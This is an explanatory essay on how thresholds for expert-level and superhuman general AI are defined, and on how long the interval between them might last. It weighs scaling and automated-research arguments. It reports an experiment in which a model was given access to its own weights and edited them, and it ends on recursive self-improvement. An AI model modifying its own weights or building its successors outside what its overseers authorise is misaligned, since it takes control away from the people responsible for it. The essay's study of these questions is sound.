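# Expert-competitive and generally superhuman AI: two thresholds and the time between them

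## Three thresholds and how they are defined

General-purpose AI is software that can do many kinds of intellectual task, including some that its developers never trained it to do. Large language models such as OpenAI's GPT-4, Google's Gemini and Anthropic's Claude are the usual examples. The same model can write code, translate, summarise contracts and answer medical questions. Narrow AI does one task or one family of tasks. For example, a chess engine can beat every human player but can't do anything else.

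A general-purpose system may beat professionals at one job and do worse than a teenager at another, so writers on the subject describe its ability in levels. A *human-competitive* system performs at least as well as typical people across a wide range of tasks. An *expert-competitive* system does that and also matches human experts at some or most tasks. A *generally superhuman* system matches or exceeds the best human experts at nearly all intellectual tasks.

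In *Close the Gates* (2024), the physicist Anthony Aguirre distinguished the levels in roughly these words and argued that nobody should build AI at the higher ones. He judged that AI was already human-competitive by September 2024, since GPT-4, Gemini and Claude matched typical people across a wide variety of tasks, though they could not outperform top experts in the experts' own fields. He expected more computing power and known techniques to make AI expert-competitive, and thought it "very plausible that this would soon thereafter bring systems that are generally superhuman". He did not specify how soon, and wrote that he did not know how far away either level was.

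*The gap* is the time between the first expert-competitive system and the first generally superhuman one. If it lasts decades, people can adjust as AI overtakes experts field by field, but if it lasts months, a government that starts drafting rules when AI first matches its experts will still be drafting them when AI surpasses them all. The length of the gap depends mostly on technology, but partly on how one defines the two thresholds, and different authors define them very differently.

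### How good, and at how much

Defining a threshold requires a standard of performance and a range of tasks. *Position: Levels of AGI* (Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues, Google DeepMind, 2023) calls these two dimensions performance and generality.

The standard can be the typical person, the trained practitioner, the expert, the best expert alive, or a whole organisation of experts. Even the lower standards are hard to define. Morris and colleagues rank a system by percentile, meaning the share of a comparison group that it outperforms, and for every level above the lowest they include only adults who have the relevant skill. For example, they would compare a system's English prose only with that of people who are literate and fluent in English. A later Google DeepMind paper, *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026), also uses percentiles but proposes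 a much wider group, a representative sample of adults with at least an upper secondary education. Morris, Allan Dafoe and Shane Legg co-wrote both papers. The choice of group can greatly change a system's percentile. A chess program with the strength of a weak club player would beat nearly everyone in the wider sample, where most people hardly play, but would rank near the bottom among club members.

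Several authors regard this as a serious defect in any talk of "human level". *The Relativity of AGI* (2026) objects that the phrase has no fixed reference point because people differ so much in education, culture and access to tools. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) makes the more practical complaint that when a definition leaves "human" unspecified, whoever claims success can quietly pick a favourable comparison group. Aguirre himself wrote in his longer essay of March 2025 that there is no "human level", because people's ability at any kind of cognitive work varies enormously and because intelligence has many dimensions. He kept the levels anyway, as rough labels for points at which AI's effects on society change. That seems right, as long as writers name the comparison group each time.

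At the top of the scale, an individual person is no longer a suitable comparison, because no one is the best surgeon, the best litigator and the best number theorist. A system that only matched the best human in each field would be far more capable overall than any individual. Aguirre writes in the chapter *What are AGI and superintelligence?* of his 2025 essay *Keep the Future Human* that no human has this kind of intelligence, and that the nearest equivalent is a large collection of top experts. Some scales also compare AI with organisations. OpenAI's five-tier scale includes AI that does the work of an organisation (Fortune, 2024), a tier that the Google DeepMind levels lack.

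A threshold also has to specify breadth, because a system may reach the standard at a few tasks, at most, or at nearly all. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel (2025), in *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance*, proposed several degrees of generality for AI agents. According to *Defining AI Agents* (2026), they did so because Morris and colleagues had treated breadth as binary, either "narrow" or "general". Their point is useful for describing the gap between expert-competitive and generally superhuman systems, which differ in breadth as well as in skill.

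Nearly everyone restricts the range of tasks to cognitive work. Morris and colleagues count physical ability as a bonus rather than a requirement, so a system could reach their highest level and still fail the "coffee test", a proposed trial in which a machine must make coffee in a stranger's kitchen. They also judge a system by what it could do, whether or not anyone uses it. By that standard, AI crosses a threshold as soon as a capable system exists, even if law, cost or habit delays its use for years.

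Aguirre later added autonomy as a requirement. In *At the threshold*, another chapter of *Keep the Future Human*, he described AGI (artificial general intelligence) as combining high autonomy, high generality and high intelligence, which only humans now do. A system that answers any expert question but cannot carry out a long plan unsupervised lacks only high autonomy.

### Aguirre's two sets of definitions

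In the September 2024 essay, an expert-competitive system is better than typical people at a wide variety of tasks and very likely better than experts at "some subset" of them. Any subset is enough, so a general-purpose model that outperforms professional translators but no other professionals would qualify. The generally superhuman level covers nearly all tasks, though Aguirre allowed that AI might still lack some "niche or abstract qualities" when it reached that level.

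By March 2025 the expert-competitive threshold had changed. The table of definitions in Keep the Future Human describes a general-purpose system that performs *most* tasks at human expert level, "with significant but limited autonomy", so our translator no longer qualifies. Aguirre placed "full" AGI above this level and treated it as another name for superhuman general-purpose AI. Such a system does roughly all human intellectual tasks autonomously, at or beyond expert level, learns efficiently, and carries knowledge from one field to another. Superintelligence became a separate level, for systems far beyond human ability in all domains and beyond humanity's collective expertise.

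The 2025 chapter is slightly inconsistent. In the running text, human-competitive and expert-competitive systems handle "a broad range of tasks" at the level of a typical professional and an expert, respectively. In the table, a human-competitive system only has to match an average human, which is a lower bar than a typical professional, and an expert-competitive one has to cover most tasks, which is more than a broad range. The table's example of expert-competitive AI doesn't meet the table's own definition. Aguirre suggested that OpenAI's o3 model, with suitable tools, might qualify "at least for mathematics, programming, and some hard sciences", but these are only a subset of tasks, which fits the 2024 definition instead.

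Raising the lower threshold from "some subset" of tasks to "most" shortens the gap by definition, because it excludes the time AI takes to progress from matching experts at a few tasks to matching them at most. "Soon thereafter" was a bold claim in 2024, but it is milder with the 2025 threshold because a system that already performs most tasks at expert level has less far to go.

The upper threshold also became stricter, which would lengthen the time between the two. In 2024, the generally superhuman level did not explicitly require autonomy, efficient learning or transfer between fields, and a system might lack these for some time after matching the best experts on set tasks. Whether the two changes together lengthen or shorten the interval is an empirical question. The lower threshold's change from a subset of tasks to most tasks looks larger, since "some subset" could mean a single profession,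 but anyone who thinks autonomy is the hard part will disagree.

### What people mean by AGI and superintelligence

The term AGI does not reliably identify any of these thresholds, because its definitions range from the median human to the best experts. As Burnell and colleagues recount, Mark Gubrud first used it in 1997 for systems that rival the human brain in complexity and speed and that could be used wherever an operation needs human intelligence. Legg coined it again independently in 2001. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026) uses it for a system at the level of the median human on most cognitive tasks. *A Definition of AGI* (2025) uses a well-educated adult as the standard. OpenAI's charter defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable ...", which Morris and colleagues judged to correspond to about the 99th percentile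 on their scale. Aguirre (2025) uses "full AGI" for systems at the level of the best experts in roughly everything.

So a person who says that superintelligence will follow AGI within two years may mean two years after AI matches the median human or two years after it matches the best humans. People also disagree about whether existing models count as AGI. After Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.5, the commentator Dean Ball claimed that it was basically AGI, or at least met OpenAI's definition. Ajeya Cotra, who edits the newsletter Planned Obsolescence, disagreed and pointed to useful cognitive work that the model could not yet do, such as running a vending machine at a profit. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, has mostly stopped using the term AGI and uses narrower milestones instead.

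Definitions of superintelligence vary just as widely. Morris and colleagues define it as a general system that outperforms every human. Genewein and colleagues set the threshold far higher, above what large groups of experts can achieve on virtually all tasks. They imagine tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts working on one problem for ten years with the technology of 2010. A superintelligent system would reliably do better, in perhaps a tenth of the time. They specify the technology because people with better tools can do more, so a comparison with humans isn't a fixed standard without it. With enough time and no limit on technology, the experts could build a superintelligence themselves and use it to solve the problem.

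The AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) measures superintelligence by distance instead. Its rule is that the lead of the AI over the best humans must be twice the lead of the best humans over the median professional, at virtually all cognitive tasks. (The median professional here is hypothetical: the middle performer if everyone who sat the SAT, the American college admission test, had trained for the job.) The group measures the leads in standard deviations, written *s*, on the assumption that ability follows a bell curve:

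*s*(AI) − *s*(best human) = 2 × [*s*(best human) − *s*(median)]

Since the median lies at zero, the AI must be three times as many standard deviations above it as the best human is. Suppose the best person in some field is at the 99.9th percentile, about 3.1 standard deviations above the median. The AI then needs to be about 9.3 above it. On a bell curve, roughly one person in 10²⁰ would be that good. Far fewer people than that have ever lived, so the group imagines drawing its sample from parallel Earths. The exact figure deserves little trust, because nobody knows whether ability follows a bell curve so far out. Still, the rule can distinguish a system slightly better than the world champion from one that is vastly better, which percentiles cannot do because they stop at 100.

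### The scales side by side

The table compares Aguirre's levels with the other scales in common use, including t-AGI and Cotra's scale. A system is a *t*-AGI if it beats most human experts at most cognitive tasks when the experts have time *t* to do each one. An extension of the idea compares the system with a group of experts instead of a single expert. Cotra's scale, from another issue of Planned Obsolescence, is based on how much output whole sectors of work would lose without their human workers.

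| Scale | Comparison group | Steps | Nearest to expert-competitive | Nearest to generally superhuman |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aguirre, 2024 | Typical people, then experts | Human-competitive; expert-competitive; generally superhuman | Better than experts at some subset of tasks | As good as or better than humans at nearly all tasks |
| Keep the Future Human, 2025 | Average people, experts, then humanity's collective expertise | Human-competitive; expert-competitive; full AGI; superintelligence | Expert level at most tasks, limited autonomy | Full AGI |
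| Morris and colleagues | Adults with the relevant skill | Competent (50th percentile); Expert (90th); Exceptional (99th); Superhuman (above everyone), each over most tasks | Expert | Between Exceptional and Superhuman |
| t-AGI | Experts with a time limit | One second, one minute, one hour, one day, one month, one year | Depends on the time limit | Roughly one year, though the bar is most experts and not the best |
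| AI Futures Project | Staff of a leading AI company, then top experts everywhere | Automated Coder; Superhuman AI Researcher; top-human-expert-dominating AI; superintelligence | Automated Coder, on the 2024 wording only | Top-human-expert-dominating AI |
| Genewein and colleagues | Median human, then large groups of experts | AGI; superintelligence | Between the two | Between the two |
| Planned Obsolescence | The human workforce of a sector | Adequacy (AI alone produces something); parity (losing the AI hurts more than losing the people); supremacy (output rises without people) | No direct match; roughly parity, in one sector | Supremacy in nearly every sector of cognitive work |

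Morris and colleagues raise the performance standard from one level to the next but keep the breadth of tasks the same. To reach one of their general levels, a system must meet that level's standard at most tasks, though it may do far better at some. In September 2023 they rated the leading language models Competent at short essays and simple coding but only Emerging, their lowest level of AI, at mathematics and factual accuracy, and so Emerging overall. On Aguirre's scale, both breadth and standard increase. A system could therefore reach Morris and colleagues' Superhuman level at most tasks but remain below Aguirre's upper threshold because it fell short at the rest.

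Unlike the t-AGI scale, neither of Aguirre's versions specifies how long the expert has. Matching the opinion a lawyer gives after an hour's work is different from matching what she produces in a year on one case. A system can be expert-competitive on short tasks but far from it over a career, so the gap between expert-competitive and superhuman AI looks longer or shorter depending on which standard marks its start.

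The AI Futures Project's milestones are the most exact and the most closely tied to one industry. An Automated Coder could replace all the coders at a leading AI company. To qualify, the AI must be as productive, working alone on 5 per cent of the company's computing power, as the human coders would be without any AI. A Superhuman AI Researcher must also match the best human researcher in what the group calls research taste, the skill of choosing directions and experiments and learning from the results. Top-human-expert-dominating AI is at least as good as top experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. To qualify, it must be able to fully automate 95 per cent of remote jobs in the United States, given a large technology company's resources and three months to prepare. It need not do all these jobs at once, but it must be able to do any tenth of them on half of the country's AI computing power.

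These differences determine which forecasts are relevant to the gap between expert-competitive and generally superhuman AI. The AI Futures Project publishes estimates of the time from Automated Coder to superintelligence. Coding is only a subset of tasks, so that period begins near the 2024 threshold for expert-competitive AI, well before the 2025 one, and it ends some way beyond the generally superhuman level. Genewein and colleagues study an even longer period, from the level of the median human to a level above whole research fields. They note that a system at expert level across a broad set of tasks would fall somewhere in between. An estimate of either period will normally overestimate the gap under Aguirre's later definitions.

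### One system, three verdicts

Even after the comparison group and the standard are settled, someone has to decide how to combine results from different tasks. For example, a hypothetical system could be ranked against people who do each job for a living.

| Task | Percentile among practitioners |
|---|---|
| Proving theorems in a formal language | 99 |
| Writing code that must pass tests | 99 |
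| Translating technical documents | 96 |
| Researching case law | 93 |
| Diagnosing patients from written notes | 91 |
| Forecasting a firm's sales | 72 |
| Designing laboratory experiments | 60 |
| Running a year-long project | 22 |

This section uses the cut-offs from Morris and colleagues: the 50th percentile for a competent practitioner, the 90th for an expert, and the 99th as a lenient proxy for the best experts. Combining the eight numbers in three different ways leads to three different conclusions.

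| Test | Competent (50th) | Expert (90th) | Near the best (99th) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average of all tasks (79) | Pass | Fail | Fail |
| Share of tasks at the level | 7 of 8 | 5 of 8 | 2 of 8 |
| Worst task (22) | Fail | Fail | Fail |

The system is expert-competitive by share of tasks under the 2024 wording, and also under the 2025 wording if it is autonomous enough, because five of eight tasks is most of them. It is not generally superhuman, because two of eight is far from "nearly all". Judged by its average instead, it is below expert level.

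An average also hides how performance varies across tasks. A second system that scored 79 on every task would have the same average but would not match experts on any of them. An average of percentiles also barely registers superhuman ability. If our system became a thousand times better than any living mathematician at formal proof, its percentile there could rise by at most one point and its average by an eighth of a point. *A Definition of AGI* similarly combines its results into a single score, on which GPT-4 reached 27 per cent and GPT-5, OpenAI's 2025 model, reached 57 per cent. Such a score is useful for tracking progress between models, but it cannot show whether a system has crossed a threshold that depends on how many tasks it does at expert level.

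The worst-task test is the strictest. *The Geometry of Benchmarks* (2025) uses a test of this kind. It groups tests into families such as reasoning, memory and social interaction, scores a system in each family by its lowest result, and awards a level only if the system reaches the required score in every family. Our system fails even the competent level because it scores too low on project management. But the result again depends on the comparison group. A manager at the 22nd percentile of professional managers may well run a project better than most of the general public, who have never run one. Compared with typical people, the same system could pass all eight tasks and count as human-competitive even on this test.

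Aguirre's words "some subset", "most" and "nearly all" suggest a measure based on the share of tasks, and his definitions make little sense if performance is averaged across tasks. "Nearly all" is closer to the worst-task test, since it allows only a few failures. Whether uneven skills make such thresholds useless is a separate dispute.

Suppose a developer's successive models reach expert level at two of the eight tasks in year 0 and at a fifth in year 4, the year shown in the table above. They reach the level of the best experts at a seventh task in year 7. If seven of eight counts as nearly all, the gap is seven years under the 2024 definition and three years under the 2025 definition, although the technology is the same. Cotra has observed the same sensitivity in forecasts of when powerful AI will arrive, where changing the definition can easily double or triple the median estimate for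 people who expect it within a few years.

The definition of the upper threshold can lengthen the gap as much as the definition of the lower one. If "nearly all" has to include the eighth task, running a project, and the models don't match the best managers at it until year 12, the gap becomes twelve years or eight, depending on which lower threshold is used. For the last five of those years, AI would equal the best experts at every task on the list except running a project.

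## The argument from scaling and known techniques

Aguirre expected generally superhuman AI to follow expert-competitive AI because he thought that the methods behind existing systems would keep working past human level. He first made the case in November 2023, in the original version of *Close the Gates to an Inhuman Future*, and revised it in September 2024 and again in 2025. The 2024 argument has five steps:

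1. General-purpose systems already match typical people across a wide range of tasks.
2. More computing power in training has reliably made these systems more capable.
3. Developers can fix the known weaknesses by scaling further or by adding techniques that already exist.
4. Nothing marks human level as a barrier.
5. Expert-competitive systems therefore come next, and generally superhuman ones plausibly come "soon thereafter".

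By 2023, the computation used in the largest training run had grown about a hundred-million-fold in ten years, and more computation had reliably made models better at the task they trained on. Language models trained mostly to predict the next word, yet they also became good at work that seems to have little to do with that, such as writing code. Aguirre inferred that larger models would almost certainly gain new abilities, although nobody could predict which ones.

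He treated the remaining weaknesses as engineering problems. GPT-4 could not reason reliably through many steps, and it handled little besides text and still images. But other AI systems could already process sound, plan ahead in strategy games and solve puzzles in simulated worlds. Developers had combined such abilities in one system without meeting a major obstacle. They were also getting better at scaffolding, ordinary software that calls a model repeatedly, feeds its outputs back to it and gives it tools such as web search.

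Aguirre was less confident about each later stage. In 2023 he thought it "near certain" that AI could beat typical people across a wide variety of tasks, "very likely" that it would beat experts at some of them, and "quite likely" that generally superhuman systems would come soon after. By 2024 he was slightly less confident about that last stage, calling it "very plausible".

### The table of capabilities

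Most of the argument depends on the claim that developers can fix the weaknesses with what they already have. Aguirre supported it with a table of 15 capabilities in which the AI of mid-2024 fell short of human experts. For each one he estimated how likely it was that scaling alone would bring AI to human level, that developers would have to add known techniques, or that they would need new ones. The estimates are his personal judgement. These are the figures from the 2025 version, in Keep the Future Human:

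| Capability | What people can do | Scaling (%) | Known techniques (%) | New techniques (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reasoning | Follow many steps accurately and check them | 95 | 5 | 5 |
| Planning | Make long plans with plans inside them | 10 | 85 | 5 |
| Truth-grounding | Answer without making things up | 30 | 65 | 5 |
| Flexible problem-solving | Spot new patterns and invent solutions | 15 | 75 | 10 |
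| Learning and memory | Keep learning, over short and long periods | 5 | 80 | 15 |
| Abstraction and recursion | Carry relations over into more abstract ones | 30 | 50 | 20 |
| World models | Predict how the world will behave, and update | 20 | 50 | 30 |
| Agency | Act in pursuit of a goal | 5 | 90 | 5 |
| Self-direction | Form goals of their own | 40 | 45 | 15 |
| Self-reference | Reason about their own situation | 70 | 15 | 15 |
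| Self-awareness | Reason about their own thoughts | 20 | 55 | 25 |
| Embodied intelligence | Act in a physical environment | 5 | 85 | 10 |
| Multi-sense processing | Combine sight, sound and other senses in real time | 30 | 60 | 10 |
| Originality | Build new frameworks of ideas | 50 | 40 | 10 |
| Sentience | Have experiences | 5 | 10 | 85 |

Aguirre changed the reasoning row more deliberately than any other after 2024. (Its new figures add up to 105, presumably by mistake.) Developers had begun training models to work through long chains of intermediate steps before answering, and he now regarded the problem as "essentially solved". He credited scaling, although his note on the row attributes the progress to "extended chain-of-thought and retraining", which someone else might reasonably count as a known technique. The columns overlap, so small differences between them mean little.

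### What his estimates add up to

Aguirre concluded from the table that AI is "quite on-track for broadly above-human intelligence" with scaling and known techniques. The individual rows seem to support this, since no capability except sentience has more than a 30 per cent chance of needing a new technique. But a generally superhuman system needs nearly all of these capabilities at once, and the fourteen small risks can add up to a large chance that at least one needed capability will require a new technique.

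Sentience can be left out, since Aguirre did not think that a powerful AI clearly needed it. If the other fourteen capabilities are independent of one another, the chance that none of them needs a new technique is the product of the chances for each:

0.95⁴ × 0.90⁴ × 0.85³ × 0.80 × 0.75 × 0.70 ≈ 0.14

The same calculation with the 2024 figures gives about 8 per cent. Either number would make the argument look weak. However, Aguirre wrote that the capabilities are not independent, and that progress in one usually accompanies progress in others. That is plausible, because a better memory should also help a system to plan and to keep its picture of the world up to date. In the extreme case, where all fourteen succeed or fail together, the chance rises to 70 per cent. That is the maximum, because all fourteen together cannot be likelier to succeed than the least likely one, world models, which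 has a 70 per cent chance of needing nothing new. The 2024 figures give the same maximum.

So his 2024 estimates are compatible with anything from 8 to 70 per cent, depending on a correlation that he described but did not estimate. The expected number of capabilities that need a new technique does not depend on the correlation. Adding up the chances in the last column of the 2025 table, again without sentience, gives 1.8. If the correlation is strong, that average would reflect a good chance that none needs one and a smaller chance that many do.

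The answer also depends on which capabilities an AI needs for intellectual work. A system that works entirely through a computer might not need a body, real-time senses, self-direction, self-reference or self-awareness. If only the remaining nine capabilities are required, the estimate assuming independence rises from 14 to 31 per cent, while the ceiling stays at 70 per cent. Aguirre similarly allows a system at the upper threshold to lack "niche or abstract qualities".

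None of this shows how long progress will take, since a necessary invention might come next year and engineering a capability from known techniques might take ten years. The estimates are also about reaching human level, so they are little help in judging how long AI would take to go from there to matching the best experts at nearly everything.

### What later systems have settled

The table describes AI from mid-2024, so later systems partly test it. Reasoning is the closest to settled, at least in mathematics. In November 2026 the newsletter writer Zvi Mowshowitz, in *AI #196*, reported that Claude and the mathematician Levent Alpoge had proved the Riemann Hypothesis, a famous conjecture about the prime numbers. Anthropic then used Claude to shorten the proof from 17.4 million lines to 76,000 in Lean, a language that lets a computer check each step. A single newsletter is weak evidence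 for so large a claim, but if the claim is true, it is hard to argue that AI reasons below expert level in mathematics.

Models that solve difficult mathematics are still inconsistent. They make basic logical mistakes and confidently give wrong answers, so grounding their answers in truth remains an unsolved problem. In April 2026 Demis Hassabis, co-founder of Google DeepMind, still listed reasoning among the unsolved problems, according to Tom's Guide's *Google's AI chief says human-level AI could arrive by 2028* (2026).

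Agency developed as Aguirre expected. He gave known techniques a 90 per cent chance of supplying it, and by 2026 companies were selling agents that operate a computer by themselves. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* (2026) reports that the model scored 72.6 per cent on OSWorld 2.0, a test of computer use, at roughly 40 minutes per task. The earlier GPT-5.6 Sol scored 65.7 per cent and took about 75 minutes. Groups of agents can also organise themselves. Pathways AI's *Coasean economics of agent swarms* (2026) describes an incident in which 1,200 OpenAI agents cooperated through a message board, sending each other more than 70,000 messages, and some became leaders because of the findings they shared.

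Planning lags behind. Snorkel AI's *Continual Learning Bench* page reports that the best model on Agents' Last Exam, a test made of long professional assignments, passes 47.5 per cent of them. On a test of building financial models in spreadsheets, the best agent passes 15.8 per cent. The best systems therefore still fail most of these long assignments, though without human scores on the same tasks we can't tell how far they are from experts. One reason for the failures, according to Aguirre, is that if a task takes 20 steps and every step has to be right, a worker who is 97 per cent reliable at each step will finish correctly only about half the time.

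Aguirre thought world models were more likely to need a new technique than any other capability except sentience, and they are still largely a research topic. According to NYU CDS's *Ying Wang introduces world model that keeps learning after training* (2026), a group that includes Yann LeCun has built one that adjusts while planning, for example when the lighting changes or an object weighs less than expected. That is useful for robots, but it is far from the general picture of the world that Aguirre's entry describes.

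Originality is hard to judge because people disagree about what counts. Aguirre distinguished recombining existing ideas, which models do well, from building new frameworks. Hassabis has proposed a hard test of the second, which The Free Press Journal's *'It's Soon': AI Mastermind Demis Hassabis Now Expects AGI Within Three Years* (2026) calls the Einstein Test. Developers would train a system only on knowledge available up to 1911 and see whether it could derive general relativity, as Einstein did by 1915. Nearly every living physicist would fail this test, so a system could fail it and still match experts at most tasks, and probably the best experts at nearly all of them.

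### Continual learning

The sharpest disagreement is over learning and memory. People keep learning as they work, but a language model learns mainly during training, which adjusts its *weights*, the numerical strengths of the connections in its network. After release the weights normally stay fixed. A user who corrects a model's mistake changes what it does for the rest of the conversation, but the next conversation starts from the same weights.

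Updating the weights after every conversation would cause a different problem. A network stores what it knows across all its connections, so new training can overwrite old knowledge. *Teaching AI to learn* (2026), an article in the online AI magazine Transformer, notes that researchers first observed this "catastrophic forgetting" more than 35 years ago in tiny networks and that it still affects large language models. The human brain divides the work between the hippocampus, which stores new memories quickly and keeps them fairly separate, and the neocortex, which changes slowly. Current language models have nothing equivalent to the hippocampus.

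In June 2025 the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel called the lack of continual learning a "huge huge problem" and predicted that nobody would solve it in the next few years. Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI who now runs Safe Superintelligence, agreed. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, said in August 2025 that the problem might be easier than it seems, and his colleague Sholto Douglas predicted a satisfying solution in 2026. Douglas's prediction looks likely to fail, at least for products on sale. On 2 December 2026, Tech.eu's *Devotion AI Labs emerges from stealth to rethink enterprise AI* described the reasoning models that companies use as still unable to learn continuously, so that staff have to guide them repeatedly, as if they were new employees.

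Developers meanwhile work around the problem with software that saves notes from earlier sessions and inserts them into the model's context, the text it reads before it answers. Pathways AI calls the results "janky" in many cases, and complains that Claude's memory brings up irrelevant facts about the user. But better versions of the workaround might be enough. In *The next big breakthrough will be AIs learning on the job* (2026), Patel sets out the optimists' case, though he has doubts about it. New employees often need six months to become productive, and a model with a long enough context could read six months of work each time. Patel estimates that a person hears and reads 2,000 words an hour, so six months, or roughly a thousand working hours, comes to about two million words. Making good use of so much text may be harder than storing it. Hassabis lists memory among the unsolved problems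 because assistants lose track of important details in long conversations even as their contexts grow.

A few researchers are trying to change the weights directly. The Rio Times' *Preprint Says AI Model Rewrote Own Weights* (2026) reports on an experiment by Jiajun Fan, Ge Liu and colleagues, who gave a model access to its own 27 billion weights, some graded mathematics problems and a workspace for testing changes. In eight sessions the model submitted three edits and withdrew the other five. The best edit raised its accuracy on unseen problems from 57.2 to 63.8 per cent. But every session started from the original weights, so the experiment did not produce the cumulative gains that continual learning is meant to deliver. Three smaller models either made no edit or damaged themselves, and nobody appears to have repeated the result independently.

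It isn't clear whether continual learning belongs in Aguirre's column of known techniques, where he put 80 per cent of his probability. His note says that techniques for it exist but that developers have not built them into large models. Mark Girolami, a co-founder of Devotion AI Labs, told Tech.eu that the problem lies mainly in how people design and deploy AI systems. That supports Aguirre, but Girolami's company sells a product built on the same assumption. Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, thinks that the models lack "fast weights", connections that change as the system runs, according to an event report by the software company Workday. If he is right, continual learning may require changing the models' basic design, and perhaps the hardware.

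### The objection that scaling will not be enough

Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist, and François Chollet, who designed the ARC-AGI puzzles to test how systems handle unfamiliar problems, doubt that larger versions of current models will ever become generally intelligent. LeCun agrees. Before leaving Meta in 2025, he said, "We are not going to get to human-level AI just by scaling LLMs" (large language models). Transformer's *Scaling works. These researchers are betting billions it isn't enough* (2026) quotes him alongside Sutskever, who thinks AI has returned from an age of scaling to an age of research. Some of these sceptics believe the structure of a language model prevents it from representing the world as people do, while others blame the way developers train it.

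Aguirre replied to Marcus and Chollet in 2024 that objections to scaling do not count against combining scaled models with other methods. He put little weight on scaling alone. In his 2025 table, he gave it a 5 per cent chance of being enough for learning and memory, so its chance of being enough for all fourteen capabilities cannot be higher. The table also includes some of the sceptics' remedies. He suggested that neurosymbolic methods, which join neural networks to explicit rules, might supply flexible problem-solving and abstraction, and Transformer lists neurosymbolic AI among the rival approaches that sceptics favour. Aguirre's argument about AI could therefore hold even if LeCun is right about language models.

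The reply is correct, but it makes the argument hard to refute. Once a method succeeds, people can nearly always describe it as a combination of known techniques. The reply also moves the difficulty to combining the techniques, about which the argument is least specific. Success in a small system does not show that a technique will work in a large one, or how long the engineering will take. Continual learning is an example.

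The evidence so far on scaling itself favours Aguirre. By early 2025 OpenAI's o3 had reportedly reached human level on Chollet's original ARC-AGI puzzles, although o3 owed much to training in reasoning as well as to size. In July 2026 Transformer found little hard evidence that scaling would soon stop working, and called the view that it would "just a hunch".

Patel's objection is harder to answer because he accepts this record but explains it differently. In *The data black hole at the center of AI* (2026), he argues that models have improved mainly because companies gave them more and better data, and that they have hardly become better at learning from a given amount of it. A person takes in about 200 million words by adulthood, while the leading models train on tens to hundreds of trillions of tokens (words or pieces of words). For each professional skill, companies pay hundreds of experts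 to write examples and marking schemes. Developers also use reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts a task many times and learns from the attempts that an automatic check accepts. This works only if the model already has some chance of succeeding.

If Patel is right, AI progress may slow at human level on some tasks, even though nothing in principle stops it there. Examples written by experts can teach a model to work like an expert, but they are a poor guide to doing better. The model has to find better solutions itself, and something has to recognise them, which is feasible for formal proofs and code. Patel adds that the task must also be "grindable", meaning that developers can run thousands of attempts on identical copies of it. A thousand agents can repair a thousand copies of the same program, but the owner of a real shopping site will block them if they all try to check out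 at once. Most of what a top manager or diplomat does is hard to check and hard to repeat, so the methods that bring AI to expert level at such work may be much slower to take it past the best experts.

The optimists answer that practice on millions of checkable tasks will teach a model general skills, such as how to keep working on an open-ended problem for weeks despite errors, and that these skills will carry over to everything else. Pathways AI judged in August 2026 that efforts to achieve this did not appear to be "hugely paying off". Whether training will generalize in this way remains the most important open question about the argument, because the case for a short gap depends on improvement spreading well beyond the tasks developers can train on directly.

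### How soon is "soon thereafter"?

Aguirre offered two comparisons to suggest how much a tenfold increase in scale might achieve. A human has about ten times as many neurons as a bear, and ten times as much training might be the difference between a 3-year-old and a 30-year-old. He did not use these to estimate the length of the gap, but a rough estimate is possible. Hundred-million-fold growth in ten years is a tenfold increase every 15 months. If that pace continued, and one or two such increases were enough to take AI from expert-competitive to generally superhuman, the gap would last one to three years.

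But these comparisons are loose analogies. Bears and people differ in brain structure as well as neuron count, and elephants have more neurons than people do. A child becomes an adult through physical growth and schooling as well as experience, using a tiny fraction of the data a model needs. Both comparisons also end with an ordinary human, while the gap between the two thresholds begins at expert level. How far AI would have to go beyond an ordinary human depends on how widely human ability varies.

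The 2025 version, Keep the Future Human, sounds more confident. It calls the path to full AGI "shockingly short and predictable" and points to the effort behind it, which Aguirre put at several times the cost of the Apollo programme and tens of times that of the Manhattan Project. He acknowledged that earlier waves of optimism, in the 1960s and 1980s, had ended in disappointment, but argued that "we should not bet on failure" this time because the current wave had already produced superhuman performance in many fields. So much money and talent does make it more likely that someone will find whatever techniques are missing, but it is weaker evidence of how long the search will take.

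A missing capability lengthens the gap only if AI can reach the lower threshold without it but not the upper one. Continual learning is probably such a capability. A system could match experts at some tasks, or even at most tasks of limited length, while learning nothing from one job to the next, but full AGI, as Aguirre defined it in 2025, has to learn efficiently. Under the 2025 definitions, continual learning will add nothing to the gap if developers solve it before AI matches experts at most tasks. If they solve it five years afterwards, the gap will be at least five years long.

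Hassabis takes the missing capabilities seriously but still expects a quick solution. In October 2026 he told the Wall Street Journal's magazine that he expected AGI within two to three years. Mint's *Why AI's deepest mind believes the world is about to change radically* (2026) reports that by AGI he means a system with the full cognitive range of the human brain. Six months before the interview, he had listed continual learning, memory and consistent reasoning as unsolved.

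Aguirre had other reasons to expect the last step to be short. He thought that many expert-level systems, running in parallel and at high speed, would probably already amount to a superhuman system. He also expected AI to take over more and more of the work of building its successors.

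## The argument from automated AI research

The strongest case for a short gap between the two thresholds is that AI could take over the work of building its successors. To speed up progress, it would only have to match experts at AI research, because AI researchers produce the methods that give AI its other abilities. A system that could do this one job would be expert-competitive under Aguirre's 2024 definition, even if it were a mediocre lawyer and an incompetent project manager. Its developer could then run thousands of copies to work on those weaknesses.

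### From Good to Patel

In a 1965 paper, the mathematician I. J. Good imagined an "ultraintelligent machine" that far surpasses every person at every intellectual activity. Because designing machines is one such activity, this machine could design a better one, which could design a better one still. Good wrote that there would then "unquestionably be an 'intelligence explosion'". *When AI Builds AI*, from CSET, a technology policy centre at Georgetown University, quotes this sentence. Alan Turing had similar thoughts, according to 80,000 Hours' *How AI-driven feedback loops could make things very crazy, very fast*.

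Good's version has little bearing on the gap. His machine already beats everyone at everything, so his explosion starts where the gap ends.

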